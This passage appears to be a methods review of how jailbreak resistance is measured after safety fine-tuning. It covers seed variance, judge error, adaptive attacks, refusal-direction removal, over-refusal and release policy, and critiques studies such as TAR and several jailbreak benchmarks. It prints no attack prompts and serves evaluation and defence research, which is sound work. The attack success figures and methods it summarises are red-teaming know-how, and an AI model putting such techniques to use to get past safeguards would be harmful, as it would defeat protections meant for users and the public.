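Suppose one run of a safety recipe gives an ASR of 25% and one run of a revised recipe gives 20%. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so the nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues found implies a standard deviation between runs, s, of about 3.9 points.

The standard error of the difference between two single runs is s√2, or 5.5 points, which is larger than the change itself. Two runs of an identical recipe would differ by at least five points about 36% of the time. With k runs of each recipe, the standard error falls to s√(2/k). An 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about

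k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/Δ².

For s = 3.9 and Δ = 5, this gives 9.5 runs per recipe. The researchers must also estimate s from the same few runs, which raises the number to 11. The table gives the corrected number for the other measured spreads.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per recipe to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, widest case | 3.9 points | 11 |
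| Chang and colleagues, jailbreak prompts written by people | 3.0 points | 7 |
| Chang and colleagues, SORRY-Bench | 2.1 points | 5 |
| *DACE*, MAGIC on WildJailbreak | 1.55 points | 3 |

The first row is a pessimistic estimate because it uses the study's most extreme case. The other rows use three runs each, too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. By the usual formula, the true value could be anywhere from about half to about six times the estimate.

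Comparing a safety-trained model with its own starting model takes fewer runs, because the starting model is a fixed checkpoint and only the trained model's score varies between runs. At s = 3.9, seven runs are enough. The comparison shows whether the recipe works on that starting model, but not whether it would work on another.

The cost of repeating fine-tuning depends on the model. OpenAI charged Fraser and colleagues $17.42 for each fine-tuning run of GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, so 22 runs would cost less than $400. Several effects in the earlier cases are small enough to need repeated runs, such as the rises of 1.8 and 4.8 points in the two Qwen models that Hoang and colleagues trained to classify harm.

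Testing more requests can't replace further runs. If p is the ASR and n the number of requests, the variance of a single run's measured rate around the recipe's average is roughly

s² + p(1 − p)/n.

Only the second term, the sampling error, shrinks as n grows. With s at 3.9 points and p at 25%, the combined standard deviation is 5.0 points for 200 requests and 3.9 points for 20,000.

### The choice of settings, benchmark and checkpoint

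Researchers' choices can change a score as much as the seed does. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined these choices in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each combination of model and dataset, and then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. The shaded bands in their graphs show variation between LoRA settings, not seeds, so the study doesn't provide an estimate of s.

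Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery, but they used a learning rate ten times lower and a different judge.

Safety scores may depend a good deal on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored their Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints with two judges. As training continued, harm fell under Llama Guard, but compliance rose under SORRY-Bench's own judge, which Fraser and colleagues had used. The judges measure slightly different things, since a model can comply with a harmful request without giving harmful information. But a paper using only one of them would report a clear trend in one direction.

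The choice of benchmark could also change whether a model appeared safer after fine-tuning. After training on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful requests taken from BeaverTails.

The study also tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weights after ordinary fine-tuning to preserve refusals. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful replies, which began at 5.1%. For ordinary LoRA, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training task. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the fewest harmful replies.

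| Training data | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 6.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions) | 7.8% | 10.0% | 7.1% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that SafeLoRA makes the Llama models safer but less accurate. This holds on all four datasets when SafeLoRA is judged by its least harmful checkpoint, but picking the best of many scores favours the method. When both methods are judged by their most accurate checkpoints, SafeLoRA is worse by 3.1 points on Science10k and 2.2 points on BoolQ. With 1,840 questions, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these gaps, but differences between runs could, and the paper reports no repeated seeds.

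### Errors by the judge

Published estimates of how often automated judges agree with people on jailbreak outputs range from near-perfect to little better than chance. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen outputs. Three judge models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of the outputs, and the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy was close to chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies. The HarmBench judge was correct on about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of a Gemma model's.

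The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that are easiest to classify. The low accuracy it reports therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to a whole test. But doubtful cases can decide whether one attack or defence appears better than another. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest ASR fell to last place after a correction for false alarms.

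It is unclear how common those false alarms were, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and says they made up 78% of the total, but 1,437 is only 22% of the 6,642 flagged replies. The 22% figure fits the paper's statement that replies became rarer as the harm rating rose, and would mean that most of the flagged replies were harmless.

There is less evidence on fine-tuned models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares human and GPT-4o labels for 300 replies from three such models. People marked 136 replies as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. These are totals, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

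Chang and colleagues found a much larger scoring error for their safety-trained models. Their judge, WildGuard, gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% on jailbreak prompts, which fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. Judges can also disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the ASRs from two recent judges differed by about 30% for each of two models.

If a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same before and after training, the expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The effect therefore looks smaller but keeps its sign, as long as the judge is better than chance.

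The sign can reverse when training changes the judge's error rates. Suppose that safety fine-tuning lowers the true ASR from 30% to 27%, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies both times. Its false-positive rate is 5% before training and 12% afterwards, perhaps because the trained model writes stranger refusals. The expected measured rates are

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5% before, and

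0.90 × 0.27 + 0.12 × 0.73 = 33.1% after.

A real improvement of 3 points now looks like a loss of 2.6 points. Any false-positive rate above about 8.5% after training would reverse the sign.

Something similar probably happened in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. After training on ARC's multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter is of no use to an attacker, and the measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

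Repeating the training would not remove this kind of error. If the judge makes the same mistake on replies from every run of a recipe, averaging 11 runs leaves the score wrong and makes it look more certain.

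## What to require before accepting a safety fine-tuning result

Repeating the training is only one of the checks a safety fine-tuning result needs. The earlier cases suggest seven requirements, each guarding against an error that affected at least one case. The requirements apply whether a paper claims that resistance rose or fell.

### A baseline and a broad set of attacks

Authors should test the starting model with the same requests, attacks, settings and judge as the trained one. Without this comparison, readers can't tell whether a 56% attack success rate after safety fine-tuning is better or worse than before, which was the problem with the GCG test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another paper's figure for the starting model is a poor substitute. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which describes a new test from the engineering consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026)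 report that they could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, different judges, newer models, and attacks that work poorly on models other than the one they were made for.

Direct requests and attacks need separate figures, because training can improve responses to one while worsening responses to the other, as TAR did. Maple and colleagues gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, both plainly and disguised by 11 jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe replies was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the disguised ones, but the difference varied greatly by subject. Disguising the requests raised the rate for violent crimes from 1.56%, the lowest of 11 categories, to 16.67%, but lowered the rate for sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%. The 1.56% is imprecise because it represents only three replies out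 of 192, but a low rate on direct requests clearly didn't guarantee a low rate on jailbreaks.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may have refused because the requests looked like jailbreaks. They may also have failed to understand the requests, or replied in a form the judge couldn't read. Safety fine-tuning on known jailbreaks could produce the same pattern. A simple control is to disguise harmless requests in the same way. A model that refuses those too has probably learned to recognise the disguise, which may not help against a new disguise.

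The test should therefore include more than two or three kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with a single judge. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and the mean success rate was 9%, but one attack worked on 82% of requests. A team that happened to test only ten of the 15 unsuccessful attacks would have reported complete protection.

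### Attacks adapted to the defence

Attacks designed for an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the best attack would succeed against a defence (*JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

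The choice of attack matters even for a model with no added defence. Chao and colleagues tried four attacks on Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful requests. Three of them succeeded 0%, 0% and 3% of the time, which on their own would suggest that the model was almost impossible to jailbreak. The fourth, which combined a handwritten template with an automated search, succeeded 90% of the time.

Authors should also state how much effort the attacker made. In the tests by Kuo and colleagues, removing the refusal direction from the SEAM model succeeded on 8% of HarmBench requests when the attacker used only the variant that had done best on a separate set of requests. With the best five variants, the rate was 90%. Five attempts take an attacker very little effort, so reporting only the 8% would have been badly misleading.

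### Repeated runs, a checked judge and usable replies

Training with several seeds and reporting the results with an interval helps distinguish a real effect from chance. Based on the variation between runs in earlier studies, detecting a five-point difference between two training recipes takes between 3 and 11 runs of each.

Authors should also check the judge against human labels on replies from the model before and after fine-tuning. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 replies. A keyword judge agreed with the experts on 56.0% of replies, and Llama-3-70B, with instructions written for the task, agreed on 90.7%. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 64.2% of harmless replies, while Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful ones.

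A judge's error rates on one collection of replies may not hold for another. Maple and colleagues report that, on replies with human labels, their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of replies on average, even if the model were perfectly safe. But on the benchmark's own replies, it gave attack success rates of 11.08% for direct requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower, presumably because the human-labeled replies were harder to classify.

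This makes the benchmark's results look better than the published error rates suggest, but leaves their accuracy unknown. If the judge raised false alarms more often on disguised replies than on plain ones, part of the 7.57-point rise could be judge error. The human labels also have a weakness, because one person labelled 819 of the replies alone. Nine people labelled the other 40 first and mostly agreed on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88).

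Finally, a fall in attack success means little if the model has stopped giving useful answers, so authors should report how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it produces gibberish. Chao and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each of the 100 harmful requests in their benchmark. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of these and Vicuna refused 9%, so some of Llama-2's apparent resistance may come from reluctance to discuss the topics at all. The benchmark's maintainers flag defences that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a very lenient limit. A refusal count alone would also miss gibberish like that produced by the retrained Circuit Breakers model, so someone has to read a sample of the replies.

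### Claims that resistance fell

One attack is enough to refute the no-loss claim, so a paper that reports a fall in resistance doesn't need to test a broad set of attacks. But the more attacks a team tries, the more likely it is to find one whose success rate rose only by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks on a model whose resistance hasn't changed, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a spurious significant rise. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such rise is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The team can correct for this by repeating the attack on new requests and reporting only the repeat as evidence.

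The attacker also has to try equally hard against both models. If researchers optimise an attack on the trained model and then run it unchanged on the starting model, the trained model will look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they found, after testing, that one of their attacks had used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models under test, to write its prompts. They warn that the model's measured vulnerability may be too high, but calculate that dropping the attack would not change the model's grade. To compare models before and after training, researchers can optimise the attack separately on each model with the same budget, then run both resulting attacks on both models and compare each model's higher attack success rate.

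A model that produces gibberish can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well open models withstand attackers who alter the weights or activations. It counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper found that without this limit, some altered models appear harmful but may be too damaged to help anyone do harm. Papers that report a fall in resistance should apply a similar limit to the trained model, or at least show that its harmful answers are usable.

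Repeating the training with different random seeds matters less for a claim about one released checkpoint, but a paper that warns about a training method needs as many runs as one that recommends it.

### The requirements applied to TAR

Kuo and colleagues report that TAR raised compliance with direct HarmBench requests. Their paper is a useful test of the list because they claim both a fall in safety and a gain. The table shows what the paper provides.

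| Requirement | Met? | What the paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model in the same pipeline | Yes | The same requests, attacks and judge for the starting model, SEAM and TAR |
| Direct requests and unfamiliar attacks | Partly | Direct requests from three test sets, and two attacks that TAR doesn't train against, but no attack by prompt alone |
| Adaptive attacks | Partly | A refusal direction computed for each model, but one fixed reply opening for all |
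| Several seeds with intervals | No | One figure per model |
| Validated judge | No | A standard classifier, with no human labels for these models' replies |
| Garbled output and over-refusal | Partly | Refusals of harmless requests and scores for ability, but no count of garbled replies |
| Release | Partly | Public training data and the main settings, but no link in the main text to weights, code or replies |

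The missing judge validation matters most for the rise on HarmBench. Judge error could explain the whole rise only if the judge wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless replies. In the comparison of six judges by Chao and colleagues, the same classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless replies, many of them to XSTest prompts. Errors on this scale are therefore possible, though the judge flagged few of the TAR model's replies on AdvBench. Anyone with the raw replies could settle the question by reading the flagged ones, of which there would be only 58 with 200 requests.

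The fixed reply opening shows why attacks need adapting. When Kuo and colleagues added it after removing TAR's refusal direction, attack success on AdvBench fell from 62% to 43%. A real attacker would leave it out or try another, so results with this opening are weak evidence of how well the model resists a better one.

The rise is credible evidence about one checkpoint, but it can't establish an effect of TAR in general. The case for TAR as a counter-example doesn't depend on this rise, because TAR's inventors also measured an increase with jailbreak prompts. TAR's apparent gain against removal of the refusal direction deserves more caution. The evidence for it has the same gaps, and the paper gives two conflicting HarmBench figures for it, though logs and raw replies would probably resolve the conflict. The model also lost about 30% of its MMLU score, so it would count as badly damaged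 by the limit that Hossain and colleagues apply to attacks.

### What existing benchmarks supply

In 2024, many jailbreak papers withheld their prompts or relied on commercial models that later changed. Chao and colleagues responded with a public archive of prompts, replies and verdicts, together with each attack's settings and number of queries, so anyone can rescore a reply with a better judge. They also standardized the system prompts and how models generate replies, and barred contributors from using the benchmark's judge in their own methods.

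The archive is now mainly useful as an example for other archives. It covers attacks and external filters more than safety fine-tuning, and its rules exclude attacks that supply the opening of the reply. Its maintainers also suggest using it as training data, which could make models safer. But a model trained on the archive will resist its prompts and not necessarily others, so those prompts are no longer a good test of that model.

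Fang and colleagues address a different problem, which is turning a published attack into code that others can run. Their language-model agents read a paper, write the code and check it against the paper, taking 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions had success rates that averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones. That average is small largely because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual attacks differed from the published rate by 5.7 points on average, and the differences ranged from −16 to +20.

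The procedure also favours a higher average. Fang and colleagues gave a rebuilt attack an extra round of repair when it fell more than ten points short, but they made no matching correction for attacks that did too well. Without those repairs, the average would probably have been one to two points below the published results. That is still close, but the typical gap for a single attack is 5.7 points, which is larger than some of the effects that safety fine-tuning papers report. Authors who use a rebuilt attack should therefore run it on both models rather than compare its results with an older paper's.

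Their experiment with five of the attacks supports releasing code, since a weak copy of an attack can make a defence look better than it is. Versions built from the papers alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% when the agents could also read the official code. One attack gained 48.6 points. The published average was 77.0%, so the code made the attacks stronger but didn't bring their average much closer to the original. The five attacks included those with the largest gains in the main comparison, which may exaggerate the benefit.

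Maple and colleagues supply a good design for paired tests, but their main measure would need changing for safety fine-tuning. They define the resilience gap as

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack,

where NVR is the share of replies that don't violate the safety standard. Suppose unsafe replies rise from 40% to 50% under attack before training, and from 2% to 20% afterwards. The gap grows from 10 to 18 points, although the trained model is much safer in both conditions. Researchers should therefore compare the rates under attack directly and use the gap only as a description of each model.

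Hossain and colleagues come closest to the testing this kind of claim requires. They got five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a TAR model, from the original developers instead of training their own, which avoids the doubt about whether the defences had been retrained faithfully that complicated the Circuit Breakers results. They tried 40 settings for each attack. On all 21 models in the study, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while preserving most of the model's ability.

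Such searches partly explain why outside testers often find less protection than developers do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside tests support only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues' software includes code for training seven defences, so other teams could use it to train the same defence with several random seeds and compare the results.

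### The case for simpler objectives

Much of the trouble with judges comes from trying to measure harm. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue that some research should avoid this problem by choosing a target that is easier to measure. They start from the standard definition of robustness in machine learning,

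δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x),

where x is an input, C(x) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may use, f is the model and d measures how much its output changes. Any attack gives a lower bound on δ*, because a better one might change the output more. A mathematical proof can give an upper bound, but such proofs are rarely practical for large models.

For an image classifier, d can record whether the label changed. A language model's output has no such obvious measure, so researchers use a judge of harmfulness instead. They also have to choose which requests count as harmful, and their attacks usually optimise something easier to calculate than the judge's verdict, such as the probability that a reply starts by agreeing. Schwinn and colleagues argue that each of these choices can bias the result, and that small changes, such as a new version of a commercial judge,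 can alter it drastically.

One proposal is to test a narrow harm that software can detect reliably, such as the use of slurs. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so if they failed to find it, the cause must be a weak attack rather than a robust model. They can't tell the two apart with ordinary jailbreak tests. The purple problem is similar but uses a forbidden word instead of a key.

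Success on a toy task may not predict safety against real misuse, an objection that Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves. In image recognition, defences that withstood small, bounded changes to pixels sometimes failed when someone changed the colours. With language models, people found by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense could defeat refusals, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a toy test leaves out.

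They answer that simple tests should complement realistic ones, which is reasonable but leaves open how much weight a simple test deserves. A training method's failure to stop a model from revealing a key is a warning, but, as with the purple problem, the method may still work for real harms. Passing such a test is even weaker evidence. The case for simple tests would be stronger if several safety methods ranked in the same order on simple objectives and on realistic attacks with human judges. Until someone shows that, simple objectives are best for checking whether an attack is strong enough, and a claim about jailbreak resistance still needs tests with harmful requests.

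### How much to release

Ideally, authors would publish the trained weights (or the adapter, the small file of changes that LoRA produces), the training data, configurations, logs and raw outputs. The Circuit Breakers case showed why outsiders need the weights and the materials for retraining. Logs can show whether a surprising number came from a failed run or a changed setting. Raw outputs let outsiders check the judge with almost no computing power.

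Maple and colleagues give serious reasons against publishing all of this. Ready-made attack prompts reduce the skill and effort needed for misuse, and developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Publication also weakens the test, since developers can train on the prompts or tune a model to satisfy a known judge. Maple and colleagues therefore withhold their attack prompts, code and judge configuration. They based each decision on the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm, because publication can't be undone.

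Chao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could find most of the information, and that the prompts would help developers train safer models. The search engine argument is more convincing for a phishing email than for advice on a biological weapon, and it weakens as models learn to do more than repeat what is online. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that software that turns papers into working attacks could help attackers as well as testers.

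Some items are riskier to release than others. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a list of harmful requests paired with refusals, but TAR and SEAM also train on harmful answers, and a biosecurity dataset could be dangerous in itself. Many teams, like Kuo and colleagues, use public data and need only state which examples they selected. Releasing the safety-trained version of an open model usually adds little risk, because attackers can already download the starting model.

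Authors should normally publish only the final weights and offer intermediate checkpoints to researchers with a specific reason to study them. Outsiders don't need these checkpoints to compare a model before and after training, and they can help an attacker, as when using them raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 68%.

Storage cost is a weak reason for withholding raw outputs, because 12,000 replies of 2,000 characters each take up about 24 megabytes. Many replies to successful attacks will contain harmful text, but authors can publish a verdict and an identifier for every reply, along with the text of refusals and garbled replies. Approved reviewers could then read the harmful ones. Repeated training costs more and may be unaffordable for a very large model. In that case, authors can repeat the recipe on a smaller model and limit their claim about the large one to the checkpoint they tested.

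A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its data and methods secret, but readers then can't verify its claim that its recipe works. The company could apply the recipe to an open model and publish the resulting weights, or give an independent tester the starting and trained models under a confidentiality agreement. If it does neither, readers should treat the result as a claim about the company's product rather than evidence that the recipe works.

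Restricted access has its own weakness, since the people who produced a result may choose who checks it. Maple and colleagues keep their prompts, replies and human labels for authorised auditors and researchers. They report that checks so far include a review of the attack code by a member of the consortium. Outside reviewers would provide a stronger check, particularly if the criteria for access were public and the reviewers could publish their findings without approval.

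### Closed models

Outsiders can test only the finished version of most commercial models. Fang and colleagues found that 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, with rates from 0% to 94%. This result is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, but it doesn't show what the safety training achieved.

Even a change in a model's resistance over time is hard to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of triggers that researchers made on open models in 2023, which also worked on commercial models. Some companies' models later resisted them, but outsiders couldn't tell why. Companies also change or withdraw model versions, so another team may be unable to repeat a test. Schwinn and colleagues propose special access for researchers, with fixed versions available for a guaranteed period and more information about training data and safety systems.

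Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark for now. With open models, they could control what happened to their confidential prompts and avoid terms of service that may forbid this kind of testing. So besides changing the technical arrangements, companies would have to give testers permission to attack the system and an assurance that the company won't keep their prompts for training.

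An evaluator inside a company could run a comparison that outsiders can't, by testing the last checkpoint before safety training and the final one, each with the product's filters off and then on. The difference in jailbreak success rates with filters off would show the effect of the safety training on the model, and the difference with filters on would show how much of that effect remains in the product. If the last stage of training also taught the model other skills, the evaluator would need a third version trained without the safety data.

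The company could publish these rates without revealing its weights or any attack prompts. It should also state the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the share of harmless requests refused.
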